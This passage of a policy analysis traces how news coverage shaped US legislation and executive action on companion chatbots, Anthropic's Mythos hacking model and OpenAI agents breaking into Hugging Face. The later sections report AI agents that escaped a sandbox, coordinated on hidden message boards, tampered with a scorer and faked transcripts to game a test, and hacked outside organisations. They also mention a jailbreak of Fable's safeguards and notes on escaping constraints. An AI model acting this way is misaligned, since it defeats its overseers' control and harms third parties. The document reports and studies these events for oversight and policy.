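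These requirements fit the Setzer case much better than they fit the Meta rulebook, since most of them concern suicide and long, absorbing conversations. The Reuters story may have made the final vote easier, but the bill would have existed without it. New York regulated companion chatbots before California did.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with parents beside him. Unlike California's law, the bill was new. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from the senator's office, lists three main provisions: a ban on AI companions for minors, a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human, and new crimes for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual content from minors or produce it for them. The original cosponsors were Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy, who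 had said in a 2023 post that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry.

The idea of an age limit predated the Reuters report. Markey had asked Meta for one in 2023. At the September hearing, Britt asked each witness for one change. Garcia said that nobody under 18 should have access to chatbots, and Torney, of Common Sense Media, answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Six weeks later, those two measures were the centre of the bill. Common Sense Media was acting as a policy entrepreneur.

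Hawley also credited the families. He told the Judiciary Committee that the bill was the Senate's response to a growing number of cases in which companion chatbots had groomed children and driven them to suicide, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The crimes the bill creates for sexual content are closest to what Reuters had revealed, but Garcia's and Doe's testimony alone would have been enough to suggest them.

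### What was binding by December 2026

The state laws bind companies, and Congress has apparently passed nothing comparable. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) lists Connecticut's SB 5 with the California and New York laws and notes that California's law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. Mills also reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases, which show that parents' lawsuits put pressure on companies directly as well as through legislators.

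Disagreement about the remedy has slowed Congress more than lack of interest has. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure was an obstacle. A Senate committee then approved four bills, some of which deal with chatbots. Several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The GUARD Act was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of June and does not appear to have become law since.

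Senators were still paying attention in December 2025, when Britt, Schatz and two colleagues asked eight AI companies to publish better safety reports and commit to long-term research on chatbots' emotional effects (Senator Britt's office, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). Outsiders seldom see how companies decide what a chatbot may say, which is why it took a leak to reveal Meta's rules. The request addresses that problem, though it is milder than a criminal penalty.

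Companies changed some products without a federal law requiring it. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on the morning of the hearing, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes both companies adding rules for teenagers' use after the criticism. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Reuters report, because the companies also faced lawsuits, an FTC study and anger from several senators.

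### Whether the bills were broader than the evidence

Critics of the GUARD Act say it goes well beyond documented harms. The ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, argued that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that the bill, which it called "a ban to keep them off chatbots entirely", takes the decision away from parents. Ambrose (2026), in the ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and recommended parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Civil liberties groups, which do not share the ITIF's backers, also objected that the bill's wording was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

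The age check would affect the most people, because a company cannot exclude children from a chatbot without making adults prove their age too. That would put adults' privacy at some risk.

Hawley replies that the bill bans children only from AI companions, not from all chatbots. ITIF describes AI companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. The sponsors can answer the case for parental controls with Doe's experience. She had set screen-time limits, used the controls available and kept her son off social media, but this had not been enough. Raine called such controls "the very, very minimum". The senators argued more broadly that companies should have to show a product is safe before children use it, as Congress already expects of other consumer goods.

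The ban's effect depends on whether its definition of a companion covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which Adam Raine started using for homework. If it does, ITIF is close to right and the ban would reach much ordinary schoolwork. If it does not, the ban would not have kept Adam away from the product his parents blame. The bill partly avoids this problem by also making it a crime for any company's chatbot to solicit self-harm from a minor, a provision that follows from the testimony much more directly than the age limit.

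An age limit also would not have helped Wongbandue, whose story was half of Reuters' reporting on the chatbots that day. Raine similarly told the senators that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son.

Several senators have offered narrower bills. In July 2026 Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed barring chatbots from romantic interactions with children and from encouraging self-harm, and requiring safeguards for parents (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). A month earlier, John Curtis and Adam Schiff had introduced a framework built on safety, privacy and parents' involvement. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that another Senate proposal, which centred on parents,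 was also too broad.

In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, saying it might amount to a total ban.

On the evidence available in 2025, the critics were right about the age limit, but the sponsors were right about nearly everything else. Meta had approved, in writing, romantic conversations between its chatbots and children, which is enough to justify prohibiting such conversations. Justifying a ban on all companion chatbots for all minors requires some idea of how often these products do serious harm and how often they help, and nobody had measured either. When Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein told the senators that "we need desperately more research".

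Narrow drafting also has a drawback, because technology companies have reportedly been trying to write state rules so that some of their main products fall outside them (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). A legislator who accepts the critics' advice to draft narrowly therefore has to check who supplied the definition.

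## Claude Mythos Preview and the US government's response, 2026

Reuters had to obtain Meta's chatbot rules from inside the company, whereas Anthropic published its own warnings about hacking with its Claude models. Much of the coverage that followed repeated or disputed those warnings, which makes it harder to separate the influence of the news from that of Anthropic.

### The request to testify, November 2025

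On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Thirteen days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to testify on 17 December at a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services.

The letter has 12 footnotes. The first cites Anthropic's report, the second cites a *Wall Street Journal* story from the same day, and the other ten read only "Id at 1". In legal citation "id." means the source just cited, so all ten would refer to the newspaper. The staff can't have meant that, because the letter attributes most of the claims those footnotes support to Anthropic by name, including the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 targets. The committee therefore took nearly all its facts from the company,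 and the press coverage was at most a supporting reference.

The letter kept caveats that a shorter account might have left out, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude had overstated its progress and invented credentials. But the committee cited no independent evidence about the campaign, and Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product.

### The announcement of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two weeks after accidentally revealing its existence. A misconfigured publishing system had exposed a draft blog post that called the model "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

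Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

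Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public. Instead it gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay.

Outsiders could check only some of Anthropic's claims in April. The company published technical details for some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known. This was a sensible way to avoid helping hackers, but reporters had to take much of the story on trust. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself" and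 that it was unclear what part people had played in finding the flaws.

Major outlets handled the uncertainty differently:

- Roose (2026), in *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity 'Reckoning'*, a *New York Times* article, attributed the danger to the company in both the headline and the first sentence.
- Friedman, in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, wrote a *Times* column that an Australian outlet republished under a headline saying the model "could be catastrophic".
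- Naughton (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity warfare*, called the announcement a "bombshell" and the model "a world-class hacker".
- Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial published the same day as Naughton's column, also used "world-class hacker", but attributed the count of flaws to Anthropic.
- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote for *Fortune* under a headline adding that the real risks "may already be out there".

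In the blog post *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, security expert Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked, with many reporters "breathlessly repeating" the company's talking points. This criticism fits some of the columns better than it fits Roose's article. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, also singled out Friedman's "alarming column".

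### What the public evidence showed

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence two months later. It separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw, for example by reading a program's code. The second is writing an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it.

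There was strong evidence of a jump in AI's ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% confidence interval ran from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics saw little difference between the two models because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

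*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar view, calling the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The model completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that attack.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove that the model was better at finding flaws, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computer time to search for them, and a large search with an older model might also have found many of them. A start-up called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws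 Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is presumably easier than finding it in a whole program.

The curl project was a harder test because its software is among the most heavily audited in the world and its developers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

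Anthropic's claim of "a leap" in both skills was well supported for one and uncertain for the other. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access to them would force developers to repair flaws much faster. Its review came out on 11 June, nine days after President Trump signed an order on AI and hacking and one day before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, so officials had little or no time to use it.

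### The April briefings and the June executive order

Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee heard about Mythos Preview from its developer, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the two companies gave them separate classified briefings in April. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement" on recent models, and Anthropic described its own as part of regular contact. The committee had been asking Anthropic about hacking since November, so it would probably have wanted a briefing even without newspaper coverage of the announcement.

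Shortly before, a different briefing had visibly frightened members without involving a restricted model. They watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, which are models that someone has manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that most of it was easy to get off the shelf and that Congress was "light years behind".

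Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does three main things about new models:

1. It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. It asks for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before passing it to "other trusted partners".
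3. It says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

The order does not name Mythos or Anthropic, and it cites no news story. But its design suggests that officials had the April announcement in mind. It is mostly about hacking, and it assumes that a developer will give a dangerous model to selected defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic had just done. OpenAI had also chosen a tiered release for a hacking-capable model in April.

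Two days later, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee, said that models like Mythos had "moved even the president to admit that there are security risks". Ramirez is a political opponent of Trump, but her interpretation is consistent with his administration's history. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's.

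Early government testing also had precedents. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to let a Commerce Department agency test their models, and Google and Microsoft had agreed to government access in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Mythos therefore seems to have opened a policy window for an existing proposal and narrowed it to hacking.

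The companies influenced the details too. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says the May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access and some industry officials had pushed for 14, before the president settled on 30 days.

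### The hearing of 4 June

Ogles opened his subcommittee's hearing two days after Trump signed the order. He said the committee had held "round tables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI laboratories" for months, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He cited no news story in his opening statement.

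Ogles repeated the company's account of its product, saying that the most advanced model "was judged too dangerous to release publicly" and that about 50 large companies had received it. He did not say that the developer had made this judgment, and a listener might have assumed that a government agency had.

The witnesses disagreed about how much had changed. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic. He said the latest models were not "a sudden or discontinuous jump" and were in line with forecasts from over a year earlier. Jack Cable, a former government security adviser who runs a start-up that secures AI-written code, said the models "aren't just hype". He said developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed. Cable's figure was probably the most useful one legislators heard, because it directed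 attention to repairs, which Congress could pay for.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised the less-noticed objection that nothing in the order would stop the government from using early access to collect vulnerabilities and exploit them itself.

### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newest model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 itself went only to selected users. Three days later the government effectively took both off the market. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed what happened from interviews with people on several sides.

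Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

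#### What officials said they relied on

No official gave news coverage as a reason. Their explanations differed in other ways:

- **David Sacks**, who advises Trump on AI, said on 13 June that the government had received a warning about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported his post.
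- **A person familiar with the matter** told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the controls.
- **A senior official** blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything.
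- **Jeffrey Kessler**, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to the department's AI testing centre as the place where such assessments happen.

Kessler's claim is plausible for the models in general. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls. But officials had only about a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter to evaluate the jailbreak itself, and the government has not published an assessment of it.

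Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what analysis his department had done and whether Anthropic's models differed from its rivals' (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Those were the right questions, and Kessler's answer in July settled neither of them.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the order was "a misunderstanding". By its account, the bypass technique was to ask Fable to read a specific program and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. It argued that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over narrow failures would stop nearly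 every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A jailbreak can be real without unlocking a model's dangerous abilities, so this does not necessarily contradict the April announcement. The dispute is over whether the jailbreak Amazon found did unlock them. Fox Business reported that it opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, while Anthropic said that no one had shown it anything beyond what other models could do. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the demonstration.

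Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, and it restored access on 1 July (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

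### Whether the publicity helped

Supporters of Anthropic's approach say it gave officials and software companies time to prepare. The Bloomberg editorial praised the company for withholding the model, briefing the government and working with others on repairs, calling this a "public-spirited process". Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, wrote that officials and companies had ignored earlier warnings about AI and hacking but that "key people believe it now". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, called for urgent action but noted that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills in 2025. If that is right, the announcement mostly drew attention to an existing problem.

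Critics reply that Anthropic gained from the alarm. A product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive, and the company planned to sell models of this class once it had safeguards, as it did nine weeks later. Sacks had already accused it in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. Wiblin published an alarmed explainer soon after the announcement, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" on whether the claims were exaggerated.

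The charge that Anthropic's warning was marketing is probably half right. Anthropic did benefit from the attention, but Epoch AI's results show that the central warning about exploits was true. Officials would have been wrong to ignore it because it came from Anthropic. They should have asked for outside tests early, especially of the claim about finding flaws.

The publicity also hurt Anthropic. In June, Sacks used the company's reputation for safety against it, writing that it had always said safety came first but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". After two months of warnings about what Mythos could do, officials had reason to treat any hole in Fable's safeguards as an emergency. They would probably not have acted within a day over a model its developer had called ordinary.

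But the rush had other causes besides the announcement. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and it had told officials that it was giving Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

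### A framework that nobody can read

The executive order set a 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". By then OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the final text may reflect that breach as well as Mythos.

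The complaint comes from more than one side of politics. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued that the order was creating an involuntary licensing system, citing Fable's withdrawal and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler gave the critics some support in July, when he told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process set out in the order. Developers are unlikely to regard early access as optional after watching a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks.

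Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued in September to obtain information about the framework (Joe Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October two Democratic senators asked officials how much industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

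Classifying the test questions is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train for it and attackers learn from it. But the threshold for coverage, the deadlines, and a company's right to challenge a decision should not be secret, because a developer needs to know them before releasing a model.

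## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, while US officials were finishing the framework that June's executive order had asked for, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is a model that takes a long series of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. Unlike Claude's threats in the 2025 blackmail test, which targeted a fictional engineer, the break-in had a real victim, so officials were responding to an event as well as to a claim about what AI could do.

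Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous agent. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The public learned the central facts from the two companies, and reporters added to them over the following weeks.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and got into other companies' systems.

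*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

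Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they set out to trick or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

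That corrected the earliest explanation, that the agents were after the test's answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as an attempt to cheat the test, and many stories reported it as a theft of answers. The earliest explanation had some basis, since Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, listed finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons.

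The independent investigators inferred these motives from the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which may not fully record what drives its behaviour. Under limits agreed with OpenAI, they examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely during one week in July. They did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own inquiry. The account of OpenAI's decisions came from the company itself.

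According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI reported that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May but did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing in July, and the agents soon had a message board again. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded it had failed on alignment (how well a model's aims match its developers' intentions) as much as on security.

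### Anthropic's three incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April. Rep. Casar's office (2026), which published a letter from House Democrats to the company, lists the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests. The models were told that the test environment had no internet connection, but it still had one after what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

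Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, wrote for Reuters that both companies' agents "had broken out of their environments". That is accurate for OpenAI's agents, which exploited a flaw to reach the internet, but misleading for Anthropic's, which used a connection that people had left open. Both companies' models then attacked organisations that had not agreed to a test. Preventing the OpenAI problem requires a stronger barrier, while preventing the Anthropic one requires checking that the barrier exists.

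Anthropic classified its incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures because the models had written that they believed the internet access was simulated. This explanation was convenient for the company. The House Democrats challenged it by citing Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what is driving its behaviour, and asking whether the company had tested the supposed belief by any other method. This is probably the best-informed question about an AI system's state of mind in any of these cases, and it applies equally to the motives that Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's agents.

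### "Rogue", "escaped" and "swarm"

Reporters described the agents in the same few words. "Rogue" is in the headline of Rozen's Reuters story and in a later Reuters report, which Deccan Chronicle published as *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* refers to "hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents", and a *Politico* headline described rogue models roaming the internet. The word is also in the title of Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. *Fortune* captioned a picture of Sam Altman by saying that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control.

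The word "rogue" is partly accurate, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task and joined it anyway. But it also suggests a system with its own goals, whereas these agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test.

"Escaped" is accurate in that OpenAI's agents got past the barrier between them and the internet. It can also suggest that a model left OpenAI's computers, but the company described models inside its test environment gaining access to systems outside it.

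"Swarm" is a fair word for 700 agents, though it makes them sound less organised than they were. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Tom's Hardware, in a story that state attorneys general cited in August, used the word for the temporary computing environments the agents used. By late September, CBS had a video about how a swarm of AI agents had hacked a company. Neither use makes clear that there were so many agents because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them at once.

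Some of the reassuring coverage was wrong too. Fortune (2026) ran a passage in July headed "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues later read, contradicts the claim that the AI didn't know. A plainer story, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), left out the agents' state of mind and opened with what OpenAI had missed and failed to act on, which is more useful to a legislator deciding what to require of a company.

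OpenAI used drier language in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), writing that the models "circumvented controls" and took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These phrases avoid exaggeration, but a reader of the sentence about "unauthorized channels" might not suspect that it covered 70,000 messages.

METR's and Redwood's investigators described the agents in more human terms than most of the journalists did. They wrote that agents "expressed great excitement" at finding the message board, that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own results, and that "recruiters" pressured others to volunteer. Their account differs from a headline about rogue AI mainly in the evidence it includes. The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning, counted how many did each thing and said where their counts might be wrong. They estimated,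 for example, that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests.

METR has also asked AI companies to investigate serious incidents by identifying what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder. Here, a "motive" is something a company caused and can change. Using a human term did not stop the investigators from asking about causes in this case, though that doesn't settle whether such terms generally help or mislead.

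### The first letters

On 29 July, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, called for a hearing after Modal Labs told Reuters that OpenAI's model had also exploited a customer's code on Modal's platform (Common Dreams, *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*). Two days later Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican and the Democrat who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. They said they were worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had seemingly failed to notice in time (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026).

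Advocates responded just as quickly. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress*, dated 31 July 2026, presents the incident as a warning about the lack of federal oversight. The group had been asking for AI rules since at least its 2023 petition about campaign advertisements.

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 questions, and 22 members sent Anthropic 17. The letter to OpenAI, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), has five footnotes. Three cite announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI, one cites *Politico* and one cites Axios. Two of the questions also name Reuters in the text:

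- Question 8 asks OpenAI to describe each case in which, according to Reuters, earlier tests had ended up with monitoring systems disconnected.
- Question 15 asks about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints.

This is good documentary evidence of what the reporting contributed. The companies' disclosures would have been enough to prompt a letter, since two firms had admitted that their models hacked strangers. Reuters supplied leads that let the members ask about particular failures. The members were careful to attribute each lead to Reuters and ask the company to confirm it.

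The House members were less careful in their narrative, which refers to "the AI agent" being "loose on the internet" for more than four days. The Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) also described a single agent in a letter with other states on 4 August, as some early news stories had. A lone agent is easier to imagine as a villain than several hundred copies of software that a company had started itself. By 10 August the House members could have known that more than one agent was involved, because OpenAI had said in a conference presentation on 6 August that agents had used unsanctioned message boards, although Wijk and colleagues did not publish their count until 26 August.

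Both companies replied. Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs, and said he was deeply concerned about the limited scope of the outside investigation (Rep. Casar's office published his responses on 2 September).

Other senators drew a nearly opposite lesson from the same event. In a letter published in August by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), they pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused too many of its requests. They worried that excessive caution by American developers, combined with sudden government restrictions like those of 12 June, would push customers towards Chinese AI. Entman's point about framing applies here, since the senators selected one true detail of the incident and arrived at a different culprit and remedy.

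### Blumenthal, Hawley and Van Hollen

Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September. Only one of the six footnotes in Blumenthal (2026) cites a news outlet, the *New York Times*, though he also quotes *Time* in a question. The rest cite METR's copy of the investigation, a website by researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI agents on an abandoned German site, a discussion on the forum Hacker News and two posts on X. Senator Bennet's 2023 letter relied far more on newspapers and magazines. Blumenthal's staff were reading the researchers directly, which brought them closer to the evidence, but nobody had checked some of it. The forum thread is his only source for the claim that agents had misused still more websites.

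Blumenthal made mistakes despite reading the original. He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as a decoy to protect the wider effort, and cited the METR report. According to Greenblatt, the "sacrificial" agents gave up their scores by ending their own runs to reveal how the scorer worked. Blumenthal also wrote that the agents were worried about being caught and worked together to avoid detection. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents who reasoned about altering their transcripts always meant to trick the automatic scorer, and they seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

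He may still be right about the German website. The researchers who found it reported that agents had used anonymity tools there and might have impersonated its administrators, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover those events.

Blumenthal's questions were better than his summary. He asked why OpenAI had limited the outside investigators, when it had learned of the other websites, what its board's safety committee had known, and why it had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable". He wanted answers by 24 September. He also promoted the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. His office says the bill would require developers of advanced systems to give information to the Department of Energy before deployment, and would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss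 of control. The bill predates the break-in, but it fits the event better than most remedies in these cases fit the events they followed.

#### Hawley's investigation

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation in a letter of the same date, which became public on 10 September. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce documents. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Hawley called it "reckless" of OpenAI not to take more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had "gone rogue", and complained that the company had redacted important details.

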